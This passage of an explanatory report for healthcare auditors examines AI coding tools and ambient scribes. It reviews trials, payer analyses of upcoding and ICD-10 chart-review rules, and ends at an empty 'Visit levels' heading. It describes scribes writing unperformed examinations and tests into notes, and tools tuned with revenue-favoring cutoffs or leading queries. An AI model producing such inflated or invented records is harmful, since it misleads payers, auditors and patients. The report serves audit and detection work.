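Coders worked faster with every model than by hand, by margins very unlikely to be due to chance, and they liked BioMistral best. The abstract says the tools saved time "while maintaining accuracy", but the main text compares coding with and without AI only on time and satisfaction, not on the accuracy of the final codes. The accuracy figures are for the models, which Dai and colleagues scored against the codes that the coders assigned. BioMistral's best version reached an F1 of 0.78. A coder who accepted every suggestion unread would therefore have improved both the time results and the model's score.

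The results for HAN show why that gap matters. On the trial's summaries it found only about one in six of the coders' codes and scored 0.22, yet coders still finished faster with it than by hand. They may have checked less carefully, and they may also have got quicker with practice. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December, so manual coding was concentrated in the early weeks, and the main analysis did not adjust for the week. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against attributing the time savings entirely to the tool.

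The Scandinavian trial did measure the accuracy of final codes. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 people from Norway and Sweden each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries through a website, for 300 coded notes in all. Nine coded ten long notes by hand and then ten short ones with Easy-ICD. The other six used Easy-ICD on the long notes and coded the short ones by hand. A senior Swedish coder had set the correct codes.

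| Notes | Method | Coders | Median time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | By hand | 6 Norwegian, 3 Swedish | 270 seconds | 62% |
| Long | Easy-ICD | 1 Norwegian, 5 Swedish | 122 seconds | 67% |
| Short | By hand | 1 Norwegian, 5 Swedish | 102 seconds | 60% |
| Short | Easy-ICD | 6 Norwegian, 3 Swedish | 119 seconds | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues found that the tool saved 123 seconds, or 46 percent, on long notes and made no significant difference on short ones. The makeup of the groups weakens both results. Norwegians can read Swedish but probably more slowly than Swedes, and the mostly Norwegian group was slower both on the long notes, which it coded without the tool, and on the short notes, which it coded with it. Some of the time saved on long notes may therefore be due to language.

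Accuracy rose on both sets of notes, but neither rise was statistically significant. On long notes, the data are consistent with the tool making coders anywhere from 11 points less accurate to 20 points more accurate. Easy-ICD also covers only digestive diseases, and the participants were doing an exercise that did not affect anyone's payment. The earlier studies that Chomutare and colleagues review are mixed, with some finding better accuracy but no time savings and others the reverse.

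Neither trial reports whether the wrong codes tended to raise or lower payment. Lu and colleagues come closest, because they ran 2,632 discharges through Taiwan's DRG software twice, once with the classifier's codes and once with the coders'. The payment weights differed significantly in 12 departments, and the classifier's were lower in 11 of them. In neurosurgery, the classifier's weights averaged 0.53 and the coders' 0.68. The likely reason is that the classifier's list lacked the principal diagnosis in 24 to 32 percent of cases each month. This is good evidence that coding software has no natural tendency to upcode, and that the direction of its errors depends on how people build and adjust it.

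Lu and colleagues write that for administrators "the goal of AI-assisted coding is to achieve best operational revenue". A hospital with that goal will notice a tool that underbills neurosurgery and have it fixed, but it may not give the same attention to ear, nose and throat, the one department where the classifier came out significantly higher.

### Lean from training and settings

Most coding tools learn from past claims. Insurers normally pay claims without seeing the chart, so payment is poor evidence that a code was right. If a hospital's coders used to add D62 for any low blood count, a tool trained on their claims will do so too. Nassar and colleagues cite an Inspector General's estimate that 42 percent of Medicare's visit claims in 2010 carried the wrong code, which gives some idea of what a model could learn from old claims. This bias is hard to see because code rates stay the same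 when the tool arrives, and its agreement with past claims looks excellent. Auditors can ask the vendor whose claims it used and from which years, whether it removed codes that hospitals later had to repay, and how the tool scores on charts that independent coders have recoded from scratch.

A coding tool that is trained further on denials learns which errors insurers catch. Insurers deny codes that pay too much but rarely object to ones that pay too little, and they check some codes much more than others. The tool will therefore drop unsupported codes that insurers check closely and keep those they don't. It may also drop valid codes that one insurer habitually refuses. Comparing payers can reveal the problem. If D62 appears on 8 percent of deliveries for one insurer and 4 percent for a stricter one, and the women are equally sick, something other than the chart is influencing the code.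 The vendor should be able to say whether the payer's identity or its past denials feed into the model.

A tool that searches only for missing codes can bias payment upward even if every suggestion is correct. The hospital in the earlier example got D62 wrong on 60 of 1,000 deliveries, wrongly adding it to 30 and wrongly omitting it from 30, so the payment errors canceled out. If it buys a flawless tool that looks only for missing codes, coders will add all 30 omitted codes and accuracy will rise from 94 to 97 percent. But the 30 unsupported codes will remain, and the hospital will collect $17,430 too much. An auditor who samples only the tool's suggestions will find nothing wrong, because each one corrected a chart.

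If a coding tool errs upward, an auditor would see many added codes in its log, hardly any removals, and perhaps no activity on stays that already had a complication code. An auditor can ask which claims the software skips, whether it can recommend removing a code, and how many codes it removed last quarter. The same questions apply to searches of old records for diagnoses to add, the practice at issue in the federal case over Kaiser's data mining.

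Thresholds are less visible. Many tools score each candidate code and show coders only those above a cutoff that somebody has chosen. Suppose 100 deliveries each score 0.4 for D62 and the scores are accurate, so that 40 of the charts support the code. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tool never suggests the code, and the hospital forgoes $23,240. With a cutoff of 0.3, it suggests the code for all 100, and if the coders accept, the hospital bills $58,100, including $34,860 it is not owed. Either cutoff might be defensible if it applied to every code. The bias comes from setting a low cutoff for codes that raise the payment and a high one for the rest. A team that tests settings against revenue can arrive at this arrangement without anyone proposing it.

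If a tool's cutoffs favor codes that raise payment, its suggestions for those codes will fail chart review more often than its other suggestions. Auditors should ask for the cutoff for each code, a dated log of changes, and the names of the people who can make them. For autonomous coding, they should also ask for the cutoff that sends a case to a person, because a high-paying code that clears it is billed without human review.

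### Lean that gets into the chart

Comparing a code with the chart works only if the chart is a fair account of the patient. Software now helps to write it.

Queries to clinicians are one way the tool can err upward. For the woman whose hemoglobin fell to 9.4, a query could ask what diagnosis, if any, explains the fall, and offer several answers, including an expected drop after delivery. Or it could ask the obstetrician to confirm acute blood loss anemia. A busy doctor will probably say yes to the second query, and the chart then contains the diagnosis in a physician's own words. The code now has coding validity, meaning that it follows from the documentation, whatever the patient's condition was. An auditor therefore has to check the query log, where signs of a leading template include near-identical answers, agreement rates close to 100 percent, replies within seconds, and few or no questions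 whose likely answer would lower the payment. The auditor also needs the vendor to provide every version of each template and to say whether the software drafts the doctor's reply.

A coding tool can code old diagnoses as current ones. Dai and colleagues found that adding the medical history to the discharge diagnosis improved their models more than adding any other section they tried. They also warn that the history mixes active and inactive conditions, and that relying on it naively risks over-coding where codes determine payment. Under the coding guidelines, a past condition counts only if it affected care during the current stay. If a woman's history lists acute blood loss anemia after her first delivery three years ago, a tool may propose D62 for her second delivery and correctly highlight the words that name the condition. The auditor should check which section the words come from and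 what date they refer to, then look for a blood test or treatment from the current stay. The auditor should also ask which sections the tool uses and how precise it is on codes supported only by the history.

Ambient scribes are the hardest case, because they write the note that everyone later relies on. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two further model reviewers discarded every finding they could defensibly refute. The remaining 618 findings were spread over 31 percent of the notes. Excluding errors that a connected patient record might have prevented, such as invented names and dates, the figure was 25 percent. In random samples, a physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

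Several kinds of error could raise a bill:

- 42 findings concerned remote consultations where the note presented the patient's history as a physical examination.
- 32 concerned planned tests that the note recorded as already done, such as an ECG that the patient still had to book.
- 14 concerned options that the clinician had only offered and the note listed as issued prescriptions or orders.

An invented examination makes an office visit look more thorough and can supply findings that seem to confirm a diagnosis, but it doesn't raise the visit's level by itself, because the level depends on problems, data and risk. An ECG wrongly recorded as done can be billed as a separate service, and a prescription the clinician never issued can raise the risk element to moderate. Other errors would lower the bill. Omissions made up 23 percent of the findings, and one product repeatedly left out the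 diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud. Fox and colleagues graded errors by clinical importance but did not calculate their effect on payment, so it is unknown whether the errors would raise or lower payment overall.

The study used no real patients, and its consultations included role-plays with actors and scenarios that the researchers wrote. The error rate also depends heavily on how strictly reviewers count errors. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it upheld rose from 9 to 79 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes they rechecked contained an error. Clinicians make such errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found unsupported statements in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. A vendor's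 error rate therefore means little without the reviewers' instructions and an error rate for clinicians' own notes.

An auditor who has only the chart will catch only the crude cases, such as examination findings recorded for a telephone visit. Catching subtler ones requires comparing the note with what was said during the visit, but GAO points out that some tools don't keep recordings or transcripts. It is worth finding out before a review starts whether the hospital keeps them, and for how long.

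According to *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026), the scribe company Abridge now sells a product that checks inpatient claims against the bedside conversation before the hospital bills. This check could expose an examination that never happened. It could equally find conditions in the conversation that nobody wrote down and prompt the hospital to add them. The vendor would also be checking claims that rest partly on its own notes. Before relying on the product, an auditor should ask how many codes it has recommended removing.

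## Looking for upward drift in claims data

Before reading any charts, an auditor can look for signs that a coding tool favors higher-paying codes, because a hospital's past claims already contain every patient's codes, dates and payments. The auditor can compare the hospital with its peers, check whether its coding changed when the tool went live, and look for discordance, meaning a diagnosis that becomes more common while its usual treatment does not. These screens cannot prove that any one code is wrong, but they can narrow thousands of charts to a few hundred worth reading.

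### Comparison with peers

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield analysis by Wennberg and colleagues, published in March 2026, is an example of a peer comparison. They used commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans covering about 62 million people. They kept only the DRGs with more than one payment tier, because a secondary diagnosis can't raise the payment for the others and including them would dilute any drift. They counted a stay as complex if a CC or MCC had put it in a higher tier. Then they separated the 10 percent of hospitals where the complex share had grown most from the remaining 90 percent.

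| Share of stays coded as complex | Q2 2022 | Q1 2023 | Q4 2023 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Other 90% | 51.2% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

From the first quarter of the study to the last, the complex share rose 13 points at the fast-growing hospitals and about 4 at the others. Part of that growth is seasonal. At the other hospitals, the share dropped about 1.5 points each spring and climbed again in winter, so a comparison that starts in spring and ends in winter overstates the growth. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the share rose 9.5 points at the fast-growing hospitals and 2.0 at the others, which is still a wide gap.

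The grouping also exaggerates the contrast, because Wennberg and colleagues chose the hospitals for their growth and then measured how much they had grown. Their anemia analysis has the same weakness. It classifies a hospital as high-growth if its share of maternity stays with D62 rose by more than 30 percent, and it includes hospitals with as few as 251 maternity stays. By chance alone, a hospital could go from coding D62 on 10 of 250 deliveries to 13 of 250, which almost meets that threshold. An auditor can avoid this problem by picking outliers from one year's claims and checking whether they are still outliers in the next year's.

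The number of deliveries matters for the same reason. If similar hospitals code D62 on 82 of every 1,000 deliveries, chance alone will usually leave a hospital with 1,000 deliveries somewhere between 65 and 99 cases. A count of 123 is far outside that range, but 12 cases at a hospital with 100 deliveries, about the same rate, would be unremarkable.

Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked reporters why two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Hashmi allowed for some correct coding but thought upcoding more likely. The fast-growing hospitals began 4.4 points below the others, as they would if they had been under-coding, and ended 4.4 points above them. Correcting under-coding could explain only the part of the rise that brought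 them level with their peers.

Peer comparison also can't detect a lean that all the hospitals in the group share, because none of them stands out.

### Change at the go-live date

The auditor needs the date each department first used the tool on live claims. The auditor then plots the monthly rate of each code for at least a year before and after that date, and does the same for departments or hospitals without the tool. A sudden rise at the go-live date is stronger evidence of the tool's effect than a gradual rise that began long before.

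*Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association web page that accompanied the March study, describes a facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the same state. This is weak evidence because it covers one facility out of many and measures the increase from the announcement. Hospitals may announce a tool when they sign the contract, months before anyone uses it, or after a long pilot.

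Even an auditor who has the right date may have trouble isolating the tool's effect, because hospitals tend to introduce software along with training, new note templates or extra documentation specialists, any of which could raise coding levels without AI. A tool that goes live on October 1 also coincides with Medicare's new payment weights. The auditor should ask what else the hospital changed that quarter.

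### Anemia without transfusions

The discordance screen is based on the idea that sicker patients usually get more treatment. Wennberg and colleagues applied it to D62 in maternity stays, using blood transfusions as the treatment because claims record them reliably. The figures below are from their study, converted to rates per 1,000 maternity stays.

| Hospitals | Quarter | Stays with D62 | Stays with a transfusion | D62 codes per transfusion |
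|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth in D62 | Q2 2022 | 40 | 8 | 5.0 |
| High growth in D62 | Q1 2025 | 123 | 12 | 10.3 |
| Other | Q2 2022 | 79 | 11 | 7.2 |
| Other | Q1 2025 | 82 | 11 | 7.5 |

At the high-growth hospitals, 83 more women per 1,000 received the code and 4 more received a transfusion. If the added cases had been as severe as the earlier ones, which had one transfusion for every five codes, transfusions would have risen by about 17 per 1,000. So severe bleeding almost certainly did not triple, and most of the new codes went to women with milder anemia.

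The new codes may still be correct. The woman in the running example, whose hemoglobin fell to 9.4, needed only iron tablets, but her obstetrician's diagnosis of acute blood loss anemia could be sound. Transfusion is a measure of severe anemia, while D62 also covers mild cases. A claim for a fixed-price stay usually won't show iron tablets or a repeat blood count, so an insurer working from claims alone can't see the treatment most of these women would get. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, written for hospital auditors and coders, argues that the association misunderstands both the payment system and the rules for reporting additional diagnoses. It is right on at least one point, because the association's web page describes each secondary diagnosis as a chance to bill more, although a second CC adds nothing to the payment.

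The other hospitals coded about 7.5 cases of D62 for each transfusion, which gives a rough way to split the rise. At that ratio, the high-growth hospitals' 12 transfusions would correspond to 90 codes, but they had 123. About 50 of the 83 added codes therefore brought them up to the other hospitals' ratio, and the remaining 33 put them above it. If D62 determines the payment tier every time, then at the Medicare difference of $581 between tiers, the 33 codes are worth about $19,000 per 1,000 deliveries and all 83 about $48,000. The split assumes that the other hospitals code correctly, which nobody has checked.

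An auditor inside the hospital can run a much better version of this check, because the laboratory system holds every hemoglobin result. If the share of women whose hemoglobin fell below 10 after delivery stayed the same while use of D62 tripled, the increase came from a change in coding rather than in the patients. Length of stay and orders for iron and repeat blood counts would show whether clinicians were acting on the milder cases.

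### From a higher rate to a dollar figure

To put a price on the drift, Wennberg and colleagues used a case-mix analysis. They compared what inpatient stays cost in 2024–2025 with what the same stays would have cost if the split between complex and simple cases had remained at its 2022–2023 level. For one family of DRGs, in simplified form:

added spending = number of stays × (new complex share − old complex share) × (payment for a complex stay − payment for a simple stay)

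Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such stays, the share coded as complex rises from 50 to 55 percent, and a complex stay pays $4,000 more than the others. The added spending is 50 × $4,000, or $200,000. A general price rise doesn't affect this figure because the comparison uses the same prices for both shares.

Inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of that, or 1.8 points, to coding intensity without a matching increase in care. But the formula has no term for care. It counts every shift toward complex stays, whether the cause is upcoding, better documentation or sicker patients. Their evidence on treatment covers only D62 in maternity stays, which they value at $22 million over the whole study period. (The association's web page gives the same $22 million as the cost of one year.)

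The association's national figures, as reported by HFMA, are much larger, at $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending for claims between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025. The published treatment comparison supports about 3 percent of the inpatient sum, and the study does not analyze outpatient claims.

The association's $942 million estimate followed in September 2026. It is the extra inpatient cost to Blue Cross companies over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary conditions account for $653 million of it. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per member per year. The estimate overlaps in time with the March figures, so adding the two would count some spending twice.

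The September analysis also applies the discordance screen to major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, coding of partial intestinal blockage in these patients rose by 55 percent and coding of excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Hashmi said that more complex cases did not bring more treatment, again citing anemia without added transfusions. The percentages are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 55 percent increase could be a rise from 2 to 3.1 patients per hundred or from 20 to 31. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the association argues such diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find.

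### The audit of one hospital system

The strongest evidence in the March study comes from one Blue Cross plan's review of patient charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions coded with D62 rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. Across all admissions, the share rose from 5.8 to 10.9 percent, while at other hospitals in the same market it rose from 4.5 to 5.1 percent. The plan reviewed maternity cases with its own board-certified obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent of those coded with D62 met established clinical criteria for the condition.

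If that rate held for all the system's deliveries, fewer than 47 of the 235 D62 codes per 1,000 in 2024 were clinically valid, and at least 188 were not. The increase therefore can't plausibly be just a correction of earlier under-coding. But 47 is more than the 29 codes per 1,000 that the system billed in 2022, so it may have been missing some real cases before it started adding doubtful ones.

Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the audit covered, how the plan chose them, what criteria the obstetrician applied, or whether the reviewers knew that the hospital was under suspicion. The plan also did not audit an ordinary hospital for comparison. The low-growth hospitals in the national data code D62 on 82 of every 1,000 maternity stays. If their patients resemble those at the audited system and the same criteria would confirm only 47 of those 82 codes, about four in ten would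 fail. That could mean that the criteria are strict or that over-coding of D62 is common everywhere. A plan can find out which by having the same reviewers audit one outlier and one typical hospital.

The plan also tested whether the woman met the medical criteria for the diagnosis (clinical validity), not whether an obstetrician had documented it. The hospital's coders may have followed the charts correctly in every case.

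### Whether AI caused the rise

Wennberg and colleagues had no record of which hospitals used AI on the claims they studied. They inferred AI use from the timing of the rise, its concentration in certain hospitals and diagnoses, surveys of AI adoption, and press releases. Some of the releases contain little about inpatient claims. One reports that the hospital group Cedars-Sinai invested in a coding company. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) also criticizes the research for not identifying which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used.

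According to its web page, the association's analysts also looked at hospitals that had disclosed their use of AI, then found other hospitals with the same billing patterns and large jumps in payment. The similarity doesn't show that the other hospitals used AI, because more documentation specialists or a new consultant could produce the same patterns.

The timing doesn't fit the AI explanation well either. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, yet the fast-growing hospitals' complex share had already risen from 46.8 to 54.2 percent by the end of 2023, more than half of their total gain. Some of these hospitals may have adopted AI early, but inpatient coding was drifting upward long before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite work that found rising severity codes between 2012 and 2019, and Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient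 Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019.

More hospitals have also adopted ambient AI than have shown a jump in coding levels. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* describes a study in which nearly two-thirds of American hospitals using Epic, a widely used health record system, had ambient AI by June 2025. If using such a tool were enough to cause a jump, far more than a tenth of hospitals should eventually show one. The type of tool and the way a hospital configures it probably matter more than whether it has one. The study also shows that researchers can find out which hospitals have adopted a tool without guessing from press releases.

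Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, has conceded that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role". That is a fair summary of the evidence, and vendors' own advertising supports it. Wennberg and colleagues collected vendor claims of a 4 percent increase in coding complexity at the California system John Muir Health and a 5.1 percent rise in revenue at Mercyhealth. Vendors, like insurers, have an interest in large numbers, but both groups report increases.

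### Older and sicker patients, and other objections

The American Hospital Association attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. It argues that patients are older and that simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, which could explain much of the slow rise at the 90 percent of hospitals. The argument is also somewhat persuasive for surgery, because moving easier operations out of the hospital leaves harder cases behind.

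A change in patient mix explains very little of the maternity figures. Women giving birth did not become much older in three years, and deliveries have not moved to outpatient clinics. Sicker mothers would also have needed more transfusions. A general change in the population would not triple anemia coding at some hospitals while leaving it nearly flat at the rest.

The AHA's main measure of sickness is the case-mix index, which is calculated from hospitals' own codes. More upcoding would raise it just as more illness would. Evidence that patients are sicker has to come from data that coders don't control, such as laboratory results, deaths or days in intensive care.

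Jennifer Holloman, the AHA's director of health IT policy, told DHInsights that the Blue Cross work did not address recent changes to coding rules that affect visit levels. That is a good objection to the $1.67 billion outpatient estimate. It doesn't apply to D62 or the DRG tiers, because hospitals aren't paid for inpatient stays by visit level.

Payers wrote the study and have an interest in its findings, which is another reason for caution. That interest may explain why they chose such a striking example and why their web page calls the pattern upcoding, although the study disclaims any judgment about clinical appropriateness or intent. Their interest is a poor reason to doubt the counts, which hospitals could check against their own claims. It matters more for the chart audit, where the payer's own doctor decided which anemias were real.

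Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had failed to capture. Others, Whaley said, "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment. A mild anemia that resolves by itself may be real and documented but cost the hospital nothing extra.

### Billing before and after ambient scribes

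Independent researchers have mostly studied AI scribes in office visits. The best-designed study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes and 867 did not.

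The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in adopters' billing with the change in non-adopters' billing over the same weeks. Each physician serves as their own baseline, so a doctor who always billed high doesn't distort the result. The model also adjusts for visit length, insurer and the patient's other illnesses. The two groups' billing moved in parallel before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

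Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units per visit (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). They also billed 1.81 more units and saw 0.80 more patients per week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra weekly units add up to $3,044 a year per physician. The gain per visit is worth only about $1.29, the same as if one visit in 31 moved up to a level that pays $40 more.

According to UCSF's own summary, weekly units rose 5.8 percent and visits rose 2.8 percent, so about half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients. Only the other half could be coding drift, and it could also reflect more thorough visits or more accurate notes. Insurers did not deny more of the claims from physicians who used a scribe, but insurers rarely read the notes behind such small differences. Physicians also chose for themselves whether to use a scribe, and Holmgren and colleagues say their study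 cannot distinguish accurate coding from upcoding.

The effect may be larger in hospital wards. Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the sums were modest because office billing is "not the moneymaker" for large health systems. Adding one diagnosis, such as D62, to an inpatient claim can be worth hundreds of dollars.

*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller pilot at McLeod Health, a seven-hospital system in the Carolinas. The pilot compared established patients' visits to 23 clinicians before and after the clinicians began using an AI scribe in October 2024. Visits billed at level 4, the second-highest level, rose by 3.8 percent, a borderline statistically significant change, while changes at levels 3 and 5 could easily have been due to chance. The estimated gain from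 coding alone was $379 per clinician per month. Including an 8.5 percent rise in visits, the estimated gain was $2,629, about six-sevenths of which came from the additional visits.

The pilot had no control group, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal variation could have contributed. They also analyzed only clinicians who used the scribe in more than 20 percent of visits, which excluded more than half of the 49 who started. Frequent users may differ from colleagues who stopped using it.

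Trilliant Health reports the largest changes but has the weakest study design. At the six health systems it followed, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose between 2018 and 2024 by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study had no comparison group without scribes, and its period starts years before scribes became common. The period also includes January 2021, when new rules based the level of an office visit on medical decision-making or total time. Trilliant's earlier national analysis found that, for established patients in doctors' offices, one of those two levels grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits between 2018 and 2023. Most of the rise at the six systems could therefore reflect the national trend, and a scribe effect of the size seen at UCSF would be very hard to detect within it.

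### A comparison that would isolate the tool

A hospital can separate the effect of an AI tool from other causes of higher coding by introducing the tool in stages and comparing departments that have it with those still waiting. In this invented example, the North maternity ward gets the tool in March and the South ward in September. The figures show the number of deliveries per 1,000 coded with D62.

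| Ward | Before March | March to August | After September |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 80 | 82 |
| South | 42 | 50 | 88 |

North's rate rises by 40 when it gets the tool. South's rises by 8 over the same months without it, so about 32 of North's added codes are due to the tool or to something that arrived with it. When South gets the tool in September, its rate rises by 38 while North's barely changes. A new hospital-wide policy or a change in the patients could explain one of these increases, but to explain both it would have to affect each ward just as that ward got the tool. Choosing the order of the wards at random would keep a ward's eagerness from affecting when it gets the tool. Giving both wards the training in March and withholding only the software from South would separate the effect of the software from that of the training.

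An insurer could do the same across many hospitals if it knew when each one actually started using its tool. It should also record the type of tool, since a scribe that writes notes and a program that searches finished charts for missing codes could have different effects. Adding laboratory results would show whether the women in the two groups were equally anemic.

Staged comparisons measure how many codes the tool added, including the correct ones. Splitting the same claims by whether the stay has another complication can show whether the tool adds codes mainly where they raise payment. A tool that detects anemia better should add the code to both groups, whereas one tuned for revenue will add it mostly where it changes the payment tier. Human coders in a hurry may also stop looking once a stay has reached a higher tier, so the auditor should check whether the pattern existed before the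 tool arrived.

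## Checking one code against the chart

Once claims data have narrowed thousands of charts to a few hundred, the auditor has to open one and decide whether a particular code belongs on the bill. Four questions settle that, and they go in this order because the early ones are quicker to answer:

1. Did an eligible clinician document the condition in an eligible encounter?
2. Does the code match the clinician's wording?
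3. Did the condition matter to this stay or visit, for example because someone evaluated or treated it?
4. Did the patient meet the medical criteria for it?

A code has coding validity if it passes the checks on documentation, wording and relevance. It has clinical validity if the patient's condition meets the medical criteria for the diagnosis. A code can have one without the other. For example, a patient may have anemia that no doctor documented, or a doctor may document anemia that the blood tests don't support.

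Most of the rules are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), published by CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics. Federal law requires anyone who reports these codes to follow the guidelines. The current edition took effect on October 1, 2026, so for an earlier discharge or visit, the auditor needs the edition in force on that date.

### Who documented it, and where

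Coders work from the documentation of the patient's provider, which CMS and NCHS define as a physician or other qualified practitioner who is legally accountable for the diagnosis. Other clinicians can supply a few details, such as body mass index, the stage of a pressure ulcer, or a coma score, but the provider has to make the diagnosis itself. For example, a nurse can record that a pressure ulcer is at stage 3 only if a provider has diagnosed the ulcer. If entries conflict, the coder has to ask the provider.

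An abnormal laboratory result does not support an inpatient diagnosis code until the provider indicates that it is clinically significant. If the provider has ordered more tests or started treatment, the coder may ask the provider whether to add a diagnosis. The hospital in the running example therefore had to ask the obstetrician about a hemoglobin of 9.4 before it could bill D62.

Federal risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits, which check Medicare Advantage plans' diagnoses, add conditions about the record. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) requires a legibly signed record of a face-to-face visit with an acceptable type of provider in the year that set the payment. Visits by live video can count. A hospital record also needs admission and discharge dates and a signed discharge summary. If an office note lacks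 a signature or credentials, the clinician can sign a CMS form to vouch for it, but CMS doesn't accept the form for a full inpatient record.

Under CMS's *Contract-Level 15 Risk Adjustment Data Validation Medical Record Reviewer Guidance* (2020), reviewers reject a prescription as proof of a diagnosis, even for a drug with only one use. Software that infers diabetes from a metformin prescription may well be right about the patient, but the prescription would not support the code. Reviewers also reject lists of conditions that the patient wrote, and code numbers with no words beside them. CMS wrote the guidance for audits of 2015 payments, under the previous classification.

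The diagnoses on a hospital claim have to come from that stay, but a plan can defend a payment category in a risk score with any valid record from the year. CMS lets the plan submit up to two records for each category under audit. So an auditor may find that the record of a visit doesn't support the diagnosis coded from it, and the plan can still keep the payment because another doctor documented the condition properly that year.

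### Whether the code matches the wording

The coder looks up the clinician's term in the classification's index, confirms the code in the main list, and codes only as much detail as the chart's words support, regardless of any code number typed next to them. RACmonitor's *CMS Issues RADV Blueprint for Handling Flawed Documentation* gives the example of a note reading "E10.65 Diabetes". E10.65 is type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar, but the only word in the note is "diabetes", so the coder reports E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications. Abbreviations also need care because "MD" can mean major depression, muscular dystrophy or macular degeneration.

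The same words can support a code in one setting and not in another. If a hospital doctor writes "probable pneumonia" in the discharge summary, the coder codes pneumonia as though the doctor had confirmed it. If the doctor writes the same phrase after an office visit, CMS and NCHS tell coders to report the cough or the abnormal test instead. A tool that applies the hospital rule to office notes will code suspected diagnoses as confirmed ones, and each code will trace to a real sentence in the note.

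A code can be correct even if it goes beyond the chart's wording. When the index links two conditions by the word "with", coders presume that one caused the other unless the clinician has documented that they are unrelated. A coder can therefore use a single code for diabetic neuropathy when a chart lists diabetes and neuropathy on separate lines. Under CMS's older guidance, reviewers were not supposed to link the two when they were listed that way, so an auditor who relies on it could reject a correct code. The rule for severe sepsis is stricter. Coders can include an acute organ failure only if the documentation links it to the sepsis. "Urosepsis", which some doctors use loosely for a urinary infection, has no code, so the coder must ask what the doctor meant.

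### Whether the condition mattered to this stay or visit

On a hospital claim, a secondary diagnosis must have affected the patient's care by requiring clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. The current guidelines call such diagnoses "additional clinically significant conditions". The words "clinically significant" do not appear in the 2023 edition as quoted in *Clinical Validation* (Carr, Ericson and colleagues, 2023), a practice brief for AHIMA, the professional association for medical records staff. The current wording gives an auditor firmer grounds for questioning a mild abnormality that did not affect care.

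Lifelong diseases can be coded with less evidence in the chart. In 2007, *Coding Clinic*, the American Hospital Association's newsletter of official coding advice, told hospitals to code chronic obstructive pulmonary disease even when it appears only in the patient's history, because such diseases nearly always need some monitoring during a stay. This also applies to diabetes, high blood pressure and Parkinson's disease. An auditor who requires treatment for every secondary diagnosis will therefore reject valid codes.

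For office and other outpatient visits, the condition must exist at the time of the visit and "require or affect patient care, treatment or management". Many auditors shorten this to MEAT, for monitor, evaluate, assess or treat. Carr and colleagues point out that MEAT is not official guidance and advise using it only for risk adjustment. MEAT is a useful reminder of what to look for, but the audit finding should cite the guideline.

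A diagnosis code can also be fraudulent because the condition is irrelevant to the visit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser submitted false codes for conditions that had nothing to do with the visit, conditions that the medical record contradicted, or both. It also alleges that doctors added many of these diagnoses to the notes months after the patient left. An auditor should therefore check the date of every addendum and read the original note without it.

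### Visit levels

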